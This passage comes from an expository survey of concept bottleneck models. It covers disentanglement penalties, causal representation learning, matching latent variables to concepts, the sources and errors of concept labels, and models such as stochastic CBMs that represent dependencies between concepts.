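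Roth and colleagues penalize those empty corners. For each pair of latent variables, they combine every value of one in a batch of images with every value of the other, find the combination furthest from its nearest image, and add that distance to the loss. If a batch has only two images, at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the combination (0, 1) is a distance of 1 from both, so the penalty is 1. The model could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same values, but then the decoder couldn't reconstruct the images.

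They trained more than 20,000 models and compared several types with and without the new term. One was the β-VAE, in which researchers can strengthen the penalty for departing from an independent prior. Scores are DCI disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 100, measured on uncorrelated test images. In the second row, the two factors have a correlation of about 0.9.

| Training data | 3dshapes | dSprites | MPI3D |
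|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 70.7 → 91.2 | 32.2 → 49.9 | 25.6 → 32.8 |
| One correlated pair | 71.6 → 80.9 | 9.5 → 19.7 | 20.5 → 28.4 |
| One factor correlated with all the others | 38.0 → 63.5 | 11.4 → 15.8 | 11.8 → 16.1 |

The new term helped in every case, but the absolute scores matter more to someone who wants to read the variables as concepts. On dSprites and MPI3D, most scores remained low enough that a typical variable must still mix several factors. The best results on MPI3D came from switching off the independence penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty was harmful.

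The impossibility theorem still applies under the new requirement. The transformations in Locatello and colleagues' proof preserve the whole distribution, including its support, so two evenly spread factors can fill a square even after they are thoroughly mixed. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they still rely on the inductive biases of the network architecture. However, their penalty may help with choosing a model, because it requires no labels and tended to be lower for models with better disentanglement scores. This relation was weaker when the training data were more strongly correlated.

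Concepts that overlap in meaning, such as "black" and "dark", can violate the requirement by definition, so a model that represented both correctly would be penalised. Very rare combinations cause a similar problem. If one image in a thousand shows a particular combination, about 94% of batches of 64 images will not contain it.

### GlanceNets

The methods so far produce latent variables but not a concept-based classifier. Marconato and colleagues designed GlanceNets to combine the two. A GlanceNet uses a VAE as its concept encoder, trains some of the latent variables to match labelled concepts, and predicts the class from those variables. Because the decoder has to reconstruct the whole image, training also pushes the other latent variables to store what the labelled concepts leave out, such as an object's position.

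*CoLiDR* (2024) describes a design in which each concept corresponds to exactly one learned factor. This suits "size" better than "attractive", which depends on many features of a face. CoLiDR's own method combines several factors into each concept.

GlanceNets also reject unfamiliar inputs. An image is rejected if its latent variables are too unlike those of the training classes, or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. In the dSprites leakage test described earlier, a GlanceNet can reject the off-centre images as unfamiliar, which leaves no concept values for a second model to use.

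This step prevents leakage by withholding a prediction, without separating shape from position. The model might reject many patients at a hospital that bought a new scanner. The step does nothing on familiar images, so it doesn't stop a grade score from leaking information about stage for ordinary patients.

GlanceNets also don't solve the problem of dependent concepts. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) points out that GlanceNets implicitly assume independent concepts and can therefore learn the wrong ones when the concepts are related. Träuble and colleagues' theorem suggests why, since a prior that treats correlated concepts as independent favours blends of them. Concept labels counteract this effect but aren't guaranteed to overcome it.

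### Time, interventions and context in place of labels

Causal representation learning drops the assumption of independence. It assumes that each image is an unknown function of causal variables $G_1, \dots, G_d$, which may influence one another. It tries to recover these variables by inverting the function, $X = f(G)$, but can usually recover them at best in an unknown order, each on an unknown scale. For a photograph of a metal bar, it might return the colour first and the temperature second, in Fahrenheit.

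The impossibility theorem still applies, so these methods need information beyond the images themselves. One source is an auxiliary variable, such as a record of where each image was taken. In the ball example, a second camera might record balls whose sizes vary more, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. Size and brightness would still be independent among that camera's images, but the blends $u_1$ and $u_2$ would have a correlation of 0.6. A method that requires independence within each camera's images can therefore rule out these blends, even if size and brightness are correlated overall, for example because one camera records balls that are both larger and brighter. The identifiable VAE (iVAE) is based on this idea.

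Time is another source of information. The DMS-VAE learns from sequences in which each action or earlier variable directly affects only a few later ones, and its training favours solutions with few such links. CITRIS-VAE also uses interventions. It learns from image sequences and a record of which variables someone changed at each step, but doesn't need their new values.

Medical data could supply some of this. The hospital could serve as an auxiliary variable, and repeated scans would give a sequence, but nobody can intervene to set a tumour's grade. The function $f$ also has to be invertible, which it isn't if a scan doesn't determine the grade.

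### Matching the learned variables to concepts

A successful causal method produces variables without names. Fokkema and colleagues show how to name them with a few labelled examples. They assume that each concept is a transformed version of exactly one learned variable, so the task is to match variables to concepts and find the transformation for each pair.

For each concept $C_i$, they fit a regression on all the learned variables $M_1, \dots, M_d$ at once. Each variable enters through $p$ features, which can be the variable itself ($p = 1$) or several curves that allow a nonlinear relation. The regression minimises

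$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert C_i - \Phi\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda\sqrt{p}\,\sum_{j=1}^{d} \lVert \beta^j \rVert,$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $\Phi$ holds the features and $\beta^j$ is the group of coefficients for variable $M_j$. This is the Group Lasso. Its penalty tends to set whole groups to zero, which removes irrelevant variables from the regression. The size of each remaining group shows how strongly that variable is tied to the concept.

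Choosing the largest group for each concept could assign two concepts to the same variable. Suppose the sizes come out like this:

| | $M_1$ | $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Stage | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Both concepts have their largest group at $M_1$, but only one of them can be matched to it. Fokkema and colleagues pick the one-to-one matching with the largest total. That matches grade to $M_1$ and stage to $M_2$, for a total of 1.6, compared with 1.1 for the reverse.

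Their main theorem says how many labelled examples this takes. It assumes random errors in the concept values that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, which fits a measurement such as size better than a yes-or-no label. It also assumes that features of different learned variables have correlations of at most $1/(14a)$ for some $a > 1$, with a stricter limit for some pairs of features when $p$ is above 1. All $d$ matches are then correct with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the penalty $\lambda$ is set as the theorem prescribes and

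$$n \ge \frac{64c^2\sigma^2\left(p + \sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2}, \qquad c = 1 + \frac{24}{7(a-1)}.$$

Here $E$ must be less than half the size of the true coefficients, so a weaker relation between variable and concept requires more examples. The number of concepts has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. At $p = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, increasing the number of concepts from 10 to 1,000 requires less than twice as many examples.

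### How much correlation the guarantee allows

Since $a$ must be greater than 1, the theorem covers only correlations below 1/14, or about 0.07. The correlation is 0.8 between grade and stage in the tumour example, and 0.5 between earrings and necklaces in Park's example. If the learned variables are accurate, they will be about as correlated as the concepts, so the guarantee doesn't apply to either pair.

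Even correlations below 0.07 can greatly increase the number of labelled examples needed. Suppose there are ten concepts and one feature per variable, and the right variable explains 80% of the variation in each concept. For a 95% chance of getting every match right, the formula requires about 3,200 labelled examples with no correlation and about 63,000 if correlations can reach 0.036. The number grows without limit as the maximum correlation approaches 0.07.

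The limit applies to correlations in the labelled sample, which vary by chance. With 100 labelled examples, the correlation between two unrelated variables will exceed the limit almost half the time. But the theorem takes the values of the learned variables as given, so a researcher could choose to label a set of images in which the variables are nearly uncorrelated, for example by labelling as many mismatched tumours as matching ones. This becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

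Fokkema and colleagues also tested the method on correlations far above the limit. In one series of experiments, they directly generated 60 variables with the same correlation between every pair, set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 or 0.99. The method made few matching errors even at high correlations, provided they tuned $\lambda$ well. Even the data generated with a correlation of 0 probably broke the assumption, because with 1,770 pairs of variables and about 1,000 training examples, dozens of pairs would exceed 0.07 by chance. The support for using the method on correlated concepts therefore comes from these experiments and not from the theorem.

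This series tested only the matching, since the variables were already separate. Other experiments started from variables learned by causal methods on two datasets. One contained simulated measurements produced by ten causal variables. The other was a sequence of 250,000 rendered images of objects such as teapots and cows, with changing positions, rotations and colours. The table gives results for the linear version of the method.

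| Learned with | Data | Wrong matches, 20 examples | Wrong matches, 100 examples | Wrong matches, 1,000 examples | Variation explained, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE | Simulated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| iVAE | Simulated | 41% | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| CITRIS-VAE | Images | 34% | 3% | 0% | 44% |
| iVAE | Images | 24% | 0% | 0% | 48% |

A few hundred labelled examples were usually enough to find the right matches, far fewer than the theorem requires. But a correctly matched variable can still carry little information about its concept. The last column shows how much of the variation in a concept its matched variable explained. For iVAE on the simulated data, this was only 28%, and replacing the linear regression with a neural network raised it to 31%. On the images, the linear regression was part of the problem, since neural networks reached 65% and 74%, although they took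 about 100 times as long to run.

The paper's subtitle, "from data to concepts without interventions", describes only the matching step. At each step of the image sequence, every variable had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random value, and both CITRIS-VAE and iVAE received a record of which variables had been replaced. The method reduces the need for concept labels, but in this experiment it used information about interventions that most collections of photographs or scans don't have.

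Fokkema and colleagues also report that their concepts had lower impurity scores than those of other CBMs and were often more accurate, even when the concepts were strongly correlated. The impurity result is less conclusive than the accuracy result because impurity scores have weaknesses when concepts are correlated.

### Comparing groups of images

Other researchers try to identify concepts without first recovering every causal variable. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a region of the space of causal variables where certain linear combinations of those variables are fixed. According to Fokkema and colleagues, the paper proves that the concepts can be recovered, up to linear transformations, from a separate dataset for each concept. This requires no interventions, but someone still has to collect images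 that share each concept, which is a form of labelling.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* uses classes instead, such as the species in CUB. It proves that comparing classes can identify the hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough, without assuming a particular type of concept or relation between concepts. Class labels are often much easier to collect than concept labels, but the diversity condition can be a difficulty. If every species had either both of two markings or neither, comparing species could not tell the markings apart.

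## Where should concept labels come from?

Methods that learn from unlabelled images need labels only to name what they have learned. In a standard CBM, however, labels are the encoder's only information about what each concept means. The model can average out random mistakes in those labels, but it will learn any mistakes that follow a pattern.

### Cost, error and ownership

Labelling takes more work as the number of concepts grows, since every image must be labelled for each new concept. Partly for this reason, most research reuses a few datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB dataset. They judged that, of the ten most popular datasets, at least six have noisy concept labels, five have missing labels and eight include subjective concepts.

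| Source of labels | Cost | Typical errors | Whose concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Highest per label | Gaps where nobody recorded a feature, disagreement on subjective findings | The profession's |
| Crowd workers | Lower per label, but CUB needed millions | Guesses, different uses of the same word | An average worker's |
| One vote per class | Nothing beyond the original labels | Wrong for images that differ from their class | The majority's view of a typical member |
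| Vision-language models | Computing time | From few errors to mostly errors, depending on the images | Those implicit in the model's training data |

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text together, so it can estimate how well a phrase such as "striped wing" fits a picture.

### One set of labels for a whole species

The majority vote behind CUB's usual labels removes many of the crowd workers' mistakes, but it can also create correlations between concepts.

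Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pictures of two bird species. In the first species, 60% of birds have black wings and 60% have black tails. In the second, both figures are 40%. Within each species, the two traits are unrelated. Across all the pictures, the correlation between black wings and black tails is only 0.04, and 48% of pictures show one trait without the other. If a majority vote within each species then sets the labels for all its pictures, every bird of the first species is labeled as having both traits and every bird of the second as having neither. The correlation between the labels is now 1, and no picture is labeled with only one of the traits.

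With 200 species, the labels won't be perfectly correlated, but the vote still discards all the variation within each species. It also distorts leakage scores that subtract the correlation between the true concepts. In the two-species example, a model that gave wings and tails identical scores would appear to have no leakage, because the labels are identical too.

The vote also labels parts that the picture doesn't show. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that training can make this worse, because researchers routinely crop training images at random. If a crop removes the tail but the label still says "notched tail", the model can match the label only by inferring the tail from the rest of the bird.

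### Mistakes that follow another concept

Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and have opposite effects on the correlation between concepts. In the earlier example, grade and stage agree in 900 of the thousand tumours. If one labeller gets the grade wrong for 40 tumours at random, the labelled grade matches the stage in about 868 cases, so the correlation looks slightly weaker than it is. A second labeller also gets 40 grades wrong, but by guessing the grade from the stage in unclear cases. These mistakes all fall among the 100 tumours whose grade and stage differ, so agreement rises to 940 cases. Both sets of labels are 96% accurate, but a model trained on the second learns to use stage as evidence of grade.

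Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared two ways of correcting a CBM's concepts at test time. A simulated expert and a large language model each answered about 80% of the questions about invented robots correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have made, and the language model's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly over the concepts, while the language model's were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for that concept alone, the sizes of the improvements were also swapped.

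### Training with wrong labels

Penaloza and colleagues report that wrong concept labels can reduce a CBM's performance by 25%. The usual loss treats each recorded label as correct. They propose a loss called Concept Preference Optimization, which assumes only that the recorded label is better than one drawn at random from the model's own predictions. If the two labels are the same, the model doesn't change.

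Let $p$ be the probability the model gives the recorded label. The size of the training step is proportional to $1-p$ under the usual loss, while its average size under the new loss is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, which is never larger. In experiments on three real datasets, the new loss consistently outperformed the usual one, with and without added label errors.

The smaller steps don't fully explain this result. The new loss makes the step ten times smaller when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 90%, but only a tenth smaller when the model gives it 10%. So a wrong label still has nearly its full effect when a well-trained model gives it a very low probability. The loss also can't detect a consistent mistake, such as a labeller's habit of guessing grade from stage, if nothing else in the data contradicts it.

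### Labellers who are unsure

A yes-or-no label can't record that a bird's tail was hidden. The workers who labelled CUB could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but most later research ignores these marks. Researchers have also handled uncertainty inconsistently. Some findings in CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, are marked "uncertain". *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) counts these as absent, while *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) gives them a value of 0.5.

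Collins and colleagues also collected more detailed labels by asking 89 crowd workers to describe two CUB birds each, covering all 28 groups of attributes. For each group, workers picked the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. The result, CUB-S, has 4,984 graded answers. Existing models had misclassified about half the pictures shown.

Most workers gave reasonably accurate probabilities, though a few gave very poor ones. Workers tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and 0 and 100 were their most common answers. The researchers judged accuracy against the average CUB labels for each species, so some apparent mistakes may be correct descriptions of an unusual bird.

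Models handled this uncertainty badly. In simulations, even slightly uncertain corrections made interventions much less useful for models trained on definite labels. With CUB's original marks, the results depended on the number researchers substituted for "probably" and on which options they spread the doubt over. For example, a worker may be sure that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether it is dagger-shaped or pointed, and adding doubt about "rounded" made corrections less effective. Training on uncertain labels helped, as long as they weren't too uncertain. On CUB-S it prevented only some of the loss in effectiveness, and some workers' answers turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

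Corrections based on the average labels for a species worked much better than those based on one person's answers. Averaging removes individual mistakes, but it may also help because a species' average labels can reveal the species. They describe the tail even when a picture hides it, which a person looking only at that picture can't do. Studies that simulate corrections with CUB's class-level labels may therefore overestimate how much a real user's corrections would help.

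### Labels from vision-language models

Debole and colleagues tested in 2025 whether vision-language models could replace human labellers. They compared three designs:

- **LaBo** (language in a bottle) uses CLIP, a network that places images and phrases in a shared space, where related ones are close together. It takes the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "black wing" as the concept score and trains only the label predictor.
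- **LF-CBM** (the label-free CBM) also starts from CLIP's similarities, but trains a concept encoder of its own to reproduce them.
- **VLG-CBM** (the vision-language-guided CBM) uses Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a phrase and draws boxes around them. Its detections become yes-or-no labels for training.

The researchers added two baselines. One was a standard CBM trained on the datasets' own labels. The other, which they call Naïve, was a CBM trained on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images.

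The experiments used three datasets. In 3dshapes, with 48,000 training images and 42 concepts, the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object. In CelebA, with 25,000 training images, the task was to predict gender from the other 39 attributes. In CUB, with 4,800 training images and 112 concepts, the task was to identify the species. Within each dataset, every model used the same concepts.

The quality of the machine labels varied widely. On CUB, Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of true labels it found). On CelebA, the best labeller was LLaVA, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On 3dshapes, CLIP scored only 0.32 and 0.30, possibly because rendered shapes look unlike the images these models were trained on. Vague concept names may also have contributed, since the dataset's eight sizes include "small",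 "slightly big" and "very big", and ordinary usage sets no exact boundaries between them.

The table gives averages over five runs. Higher is better in the first three numeric columns, and lower is better in the last two. The label score is an F1 score.

| Dataset | Model | Label score | Concept AUC | Disentanglement (DCI) | Leakage | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes | CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
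| | Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
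| CUB | CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

These AUC figures are probably not on the usual scale, where a score below 0.5 is worse than guessing. The same group's 2026 paper reports an AUC of 0.72 for LaBo on 3dshapes, while this one reports 0.31. It is therefore safer to use the column to rank models than to judge any one of them.

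Models could predict labels well without accurate concepts. On CelebA, all three vision-language designs predicted gender slightly better than the standard CBM did, even though their concepts were much less accurate.

Debole and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. Their figures support this for leakage but not for disentanglement. Across their 15 rows of results, concept AUC has a correlation of about −0.15 with leakage and about 0.97 with disentanglement. The models with the most accurate concepts were also the least entangled and had the lowest impurity. The leakage scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a model can score well when its concepts carry little information of any kind. LaBo, for example, had almost no leakage on CUB but identified few of the birds.

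Which concepts were entangled depended on the labeller. On CelebA, the model trained on LLaVA's answers mixed "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" with other concepts. The CLIP-based models did this most with "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling", while VLG-CBM did it most with "gray hair" and "pale skin". This suggests that models can inherit a labeller's associations.

The way researchers ask for labels can also give the labeller clues about the answer. The prompt for LLaVA named the image's class, which on CelebA is the person's gender, before asking about a concept such as a moustache. LLaVA could then answer from the gender rather than the face. This may be one reason the resulting model had a leakage score of 0.99 on CelebA.

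### Concepts that only look like concepts

Many researchers also let a language model choose the concepts. For CUB, the original versions of the three designs used 370 concepts (LF-CBM), 723 (VLG-CBM) and at least 2,000 (LaBo), compared with 112 in the standard set. Some of the generated concepts, such as "a loud, harsh cry", can't be seen in a photograph, and others, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", have nothing to do with birds.

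Accuracy doesn't expose these mistakes. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and then with terms from Roman law. Linear models using these replacements still correctly classified more than 85% of images in ImageNet100, a dataset of everyday objects.

LF-CBM multiplies the image features $f(x)$ by one matrix to get concept scores, $W_c f(x)$, and multiplies those scores by another to get the label, $W_f W_c f(x)$. The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so with enough concepts the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step before the concept scores so that accuracy depends on which concepts the model uses. This can reveal that a list of concepts is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that the score for "black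 wing" responds to black wings.

Correcting concepts at test time can reduce a model's accuracy if it was trained on machine labels. In one of their robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues kept the same 12 concepts but replaced the true training labels with CLIP's. Supplying the true concept values at test time then reduced the accuracy of an energy-based model from 83.8% to 72.9%, and that of a label-free CBM from 71.9% to 53.6%. The same corrections had helped the energy-based model when it was trained on true labels. Rounding the machine-labelled models' own concept predictions reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so these models had been relying on information leaked through the unrounded values.

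Some experiments also use CLIP's labels as the ground truth. In Park's experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, CLIP supplied the concept labels and a GPT model supplied the concept names, 143 for CIFAR-10 and 892 for CIFAR-100. High concept accuracy on such data means that a model's predictions match CLIP's labels, which may differ from a person's.

### Adding a few human labels

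People could label a small sample of images, and a model could label the rest. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) take the concept labels from people and use a vision model to measure how similar images are. For each concept, a Gaussian process predicts the value for a new image from labelled images close to it in the vision model's internal space. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is high when no labelled image is nearby.

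The researchers started with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table compares the result with the best model that used only machine labels and with a CBM trained on all the human labels. The skin-lesion concepts are seven mutually exclusive diagnoses.

| Dataset | Concept F1: machine labels | Concept F1: 340 images | Concept F1: all labels | Disentanglement: machine labels | Disentanglement: 340 images | Disentanglement: all labels |
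|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

These results come from comparing images with CLIP. With DINO, a vision network trained without text, the CUB scores rose to 0.89 and 0.71. The method may succeed partly because CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so it can copy them from any labelled bird of that species.

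On CelebA, the small sample closed more than half the accuracy gap but only about a quarter of the disentanglement gap. A few hundred labels may therefore be enough to detect a concept in typical images but too few to separate it from the concepts that usually appear with it.

Other researchers try to limit the damage from machine labels. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the uncertainty of each label from a language model and account for it during training. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a method that labels up to about 1,000 images per concept and marks the rest as unlabelled. This avoids the problem in the knee x-ray data, where missing answers were treated as "absent".

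### Labels that separate dependent concepts

If grade and stage agree in 90% of patients, a random sample of 340 tumours will contain about 34 mismatched cases, and only about 17 of them will be high-grade and early-stage. Only mismatched cases show whether a detector responds to grade or stage, so labelling more of them would help more than labelling more cases at random. Heidemann and colleagues' success with reweighting mismatched images supports this.

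Mismatched cases are hard to find before someone labels them. If the stage is already on file, a hospital could ask pathologists to check the patients whose predicted grade doesn't fit their stage. But this fails in the worst case, when the grade detector responds only to stage, because its predictions will always fit. The hospital therefore also needs to label some randomly chosen cases.

Asking for labels on the concepts a model is least sure of has a similar weakness. In Debole and colleagues' 2026 experiments, this improved concept accuracy more than asking about concepts at random. However, a detector that has learned to use stage may be confidently wrong about mismatched tumours, so this method might never select them. The experiments measured average accuracy, without separate results for mismatched cases.

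Edited images can supply rare combinations of concepts. If someone edits a man's necktie out of a photo, the label for "necktie" changes and the label for "beard" doesn't, so the original and edited images together show directly that the two concepts are separate. The strongest evidence for such pairs comes from Träuble and colleagues' experiments, but they used controlled datasets in which nothing else changed. An editing program that also altered the man's collar or jaw would teach the model a new false association.

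Labels can also mark where a concept is. VLG-CBM can train on image regions cut out using Grounding DINO's bounding boxes, so that a concept's score depends less on its surroundings. It was the least entangled of the machine-labelled models on CUB but the most entangled on CelebA. These results are only weak evidence about the effect of regions, because Debole and colleagues set the chance of using a cut-out at 10% on CUB and 1% elsewhere, and the labels were far more accurate on CUB. Regions also can't separate concepts that describe the same pixels, such as "black" and "dark".

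### A language model with 33,000 concepts

Human labelling is impractical for the text used to train a large language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs with a supervised concept layer just before its output. Each prediction is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder, and users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

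The labels come from an automated system called Atlas, which extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. The researchers then trained an annotator to apply these concepts to short passages and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller test models, Madsen and colleagues found that as computing power increased, concept prediction improved and named concepts became easier to distinguish from the unnamed remainder. Dependent concepts, however, must be separated from one another, which is a different task.

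The researchers also had people assess how interpretable the Atlas concepts were. Even a concept that people find clear can be attached to the wrong passages, so this study can't replace checking a sample of the labels against human judgement. That check would be most informative for passages that contain only one of two concepts that usually occur together. If Atlas tends to add one whenever it finds the other, a model trained on its labels will learn to do the same, which will raise its measured accuracy.

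## Should a model represent the links between concepts instead of removing them?

Better labels can help a model tell tumour grade from tumour stage, but the two will still tend to occur together, and that is useful information. A doctor who learns that a tumour is high-grade will think a late stage more likely. A standard CBM can't update its prediction of stage when someone corrects the grade. Several newer designs can, because they learn how concepts are related as well as how to detect each one.

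### What separate prediction loses

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who corrects the primary colour of a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over. With a standard CBM, the user still has to check the crown, belly and breast separately.

In symbols, let $c_S$ be the concepts a user has corrected, $c_R$ the remaining ones and $x$ the image. A standard CBM assumes that

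$$p(c_R \mid x, c_S) = p(c_R \mid x),$$

so a correction provides no information about any other concept.

This assumption also makes the model bad at estimating the probability of whole combinations of concepts. Park measured the probability that different models assigned to the correct combination of all 112 concepts in CUB. For a hard CBM, which passes only yes-or-no values to its label predictor, the geometric mean of this probability was about one in 17 million. For Park's latent class CBM, described below, it was about 0.3, although the two models' accuracy on individual concepts differed by less than one percentage point. Part of this gap comes from the dataset. The majority vote leaves at most 200 combinations in CUB, so a model that learns which ones occur can rule out almost all others.

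### Do ordinary models learn the links anyway?

*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, by Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, examines whether models learn these links without being designed to. The researchers represented each concept as a vector and checked whether related concepts had similar vectors. In one dataset of handwritten digits, each digit had its own colour. With concept embedding models, a concept's nearest neighbour was its matching digit or colour only 87% of the time, and results varied widely between runs. With concept activation vectors, the match was correct every time. But on CUB and dSprites, both kinds of vector gave noticeably different neighbours when the researchers retrained with a new random seed.

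The distance between two concepts' vectors is only an indirect test of whether a model represents the link between them. A model whose vectors for "2" and "red" are far apart may be doing what its user wants, and it could still use the relation between the two concepts elsewhere in the network.

In a second, more practical experiment, a user supplied some concepts, and the researchers filled in each of the others with the average value of the most similar supplied ones. When they measured similarity by how often concepts occurred together in the training labels, accuracy on CUB improved, mainly when the user had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts. When they used the models' own vectors instead, accuracy fell by up to 10%. Longer training did not make up for leaving out the label statistics, since models trained for 50 passes through the data with the statistics did better than models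 trained for 100 passes without them.

### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez made an early attempt to build the links in, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They used hard concepts, so that no extra information could pass through the decimals, and predicted the concepts in a fixed order. Each prediction uses the image and all the earlier concepts:

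$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

In an autoregressive CBM that predicts grade before stage, correcting the grade changes the stage prediction directly. Correcting the stage is harder because the model has already predicted the grade. It has to sample many possible grades and weight each one by how well it fits the corrected stage.

Suppose the image gives a 50% probability of high grade, and late stage has a probability of 90% for high-grade tumours and 10% for low-grade ones. Out of 1,000 draws, about 500 are high-grade and get a weight of 0.9 each, totalling 450. The other 500 get a weight of 0.1 each, totalling 50. The probability of high grade given late stage is therefore 450 out of 500, or 90%. This is easy with two concepts, but with 112 the model needs many draws to cover the plausible combinations.

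As Makonnen and colleagues describe, Havasi and colleagues also added a side channel that carries information the concepts leave out. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), this raises accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared an autoregressive CBM with a hard CBM that predicts concepts separately. Before any corrections, the autoregressive model correctly identified 69.2% of CUB birds and the hard CBM 67.7%. On CIFAR-10, where CLIP supplied the concept labels, the autoregressive model scored 68.9% and the hard CBM 69.7%. Corrections improved the autoregressive model's accuracy more, but it took 15 times as long to run on the CUB test set.

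### A joint distribution over concept scores

Vandenhirtz and colleagues' design, the stochastic CBM, avoids the fixed order. It gives each concept a score $\eta$, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the function $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%. For each image, the encoder predicts the mean of every score and the covariance of every pair, which measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. These means and covariances define a joint normal distribution. The model draws scores from this distribution, turns them into yes-or-no concepts and passes these to the label predictor.

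When a user corrects one concept, the model moves that concept's score and shifts the others in proportion to their covariance with it. For grade and stage, the rule is

$$\text{new stage score} = \mu_{\text{stage}} + \frac{\text{covariance}}{\text{variance of grade}}\,\bigl(\text{new grade score} - \mu_{\text{grade}}\bigr),$$

where $\mu$ is the average the encoder predicted. Suppose both scores have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The encoder predicts −1 for grade and −0.5 for stage, so it considers both high grade and late stage unlikely. A pathologist reports that the tumour is high-grade, and the grade score rises to 2:

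- The grade score has moved by 2 − (−1) = 3.
- The stage score moves by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, from −0.5 to 1.9.
- The probability of late stage rises from $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$ to $\sigma(1.9) \approx 0.87$.
- The variance of the stage score falls from 1 to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the model is also more certain about it.

The result depends on how far the grade score moves, and "high grade" doesn't correspond to a specific number. Vandenhirtz and colleagues move the score as far as possible in the right direction within a region that contains 99% of the distribution, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a single concept. The grade score in the example would rise to 1.58, and the probability of late stage to about 0.83.

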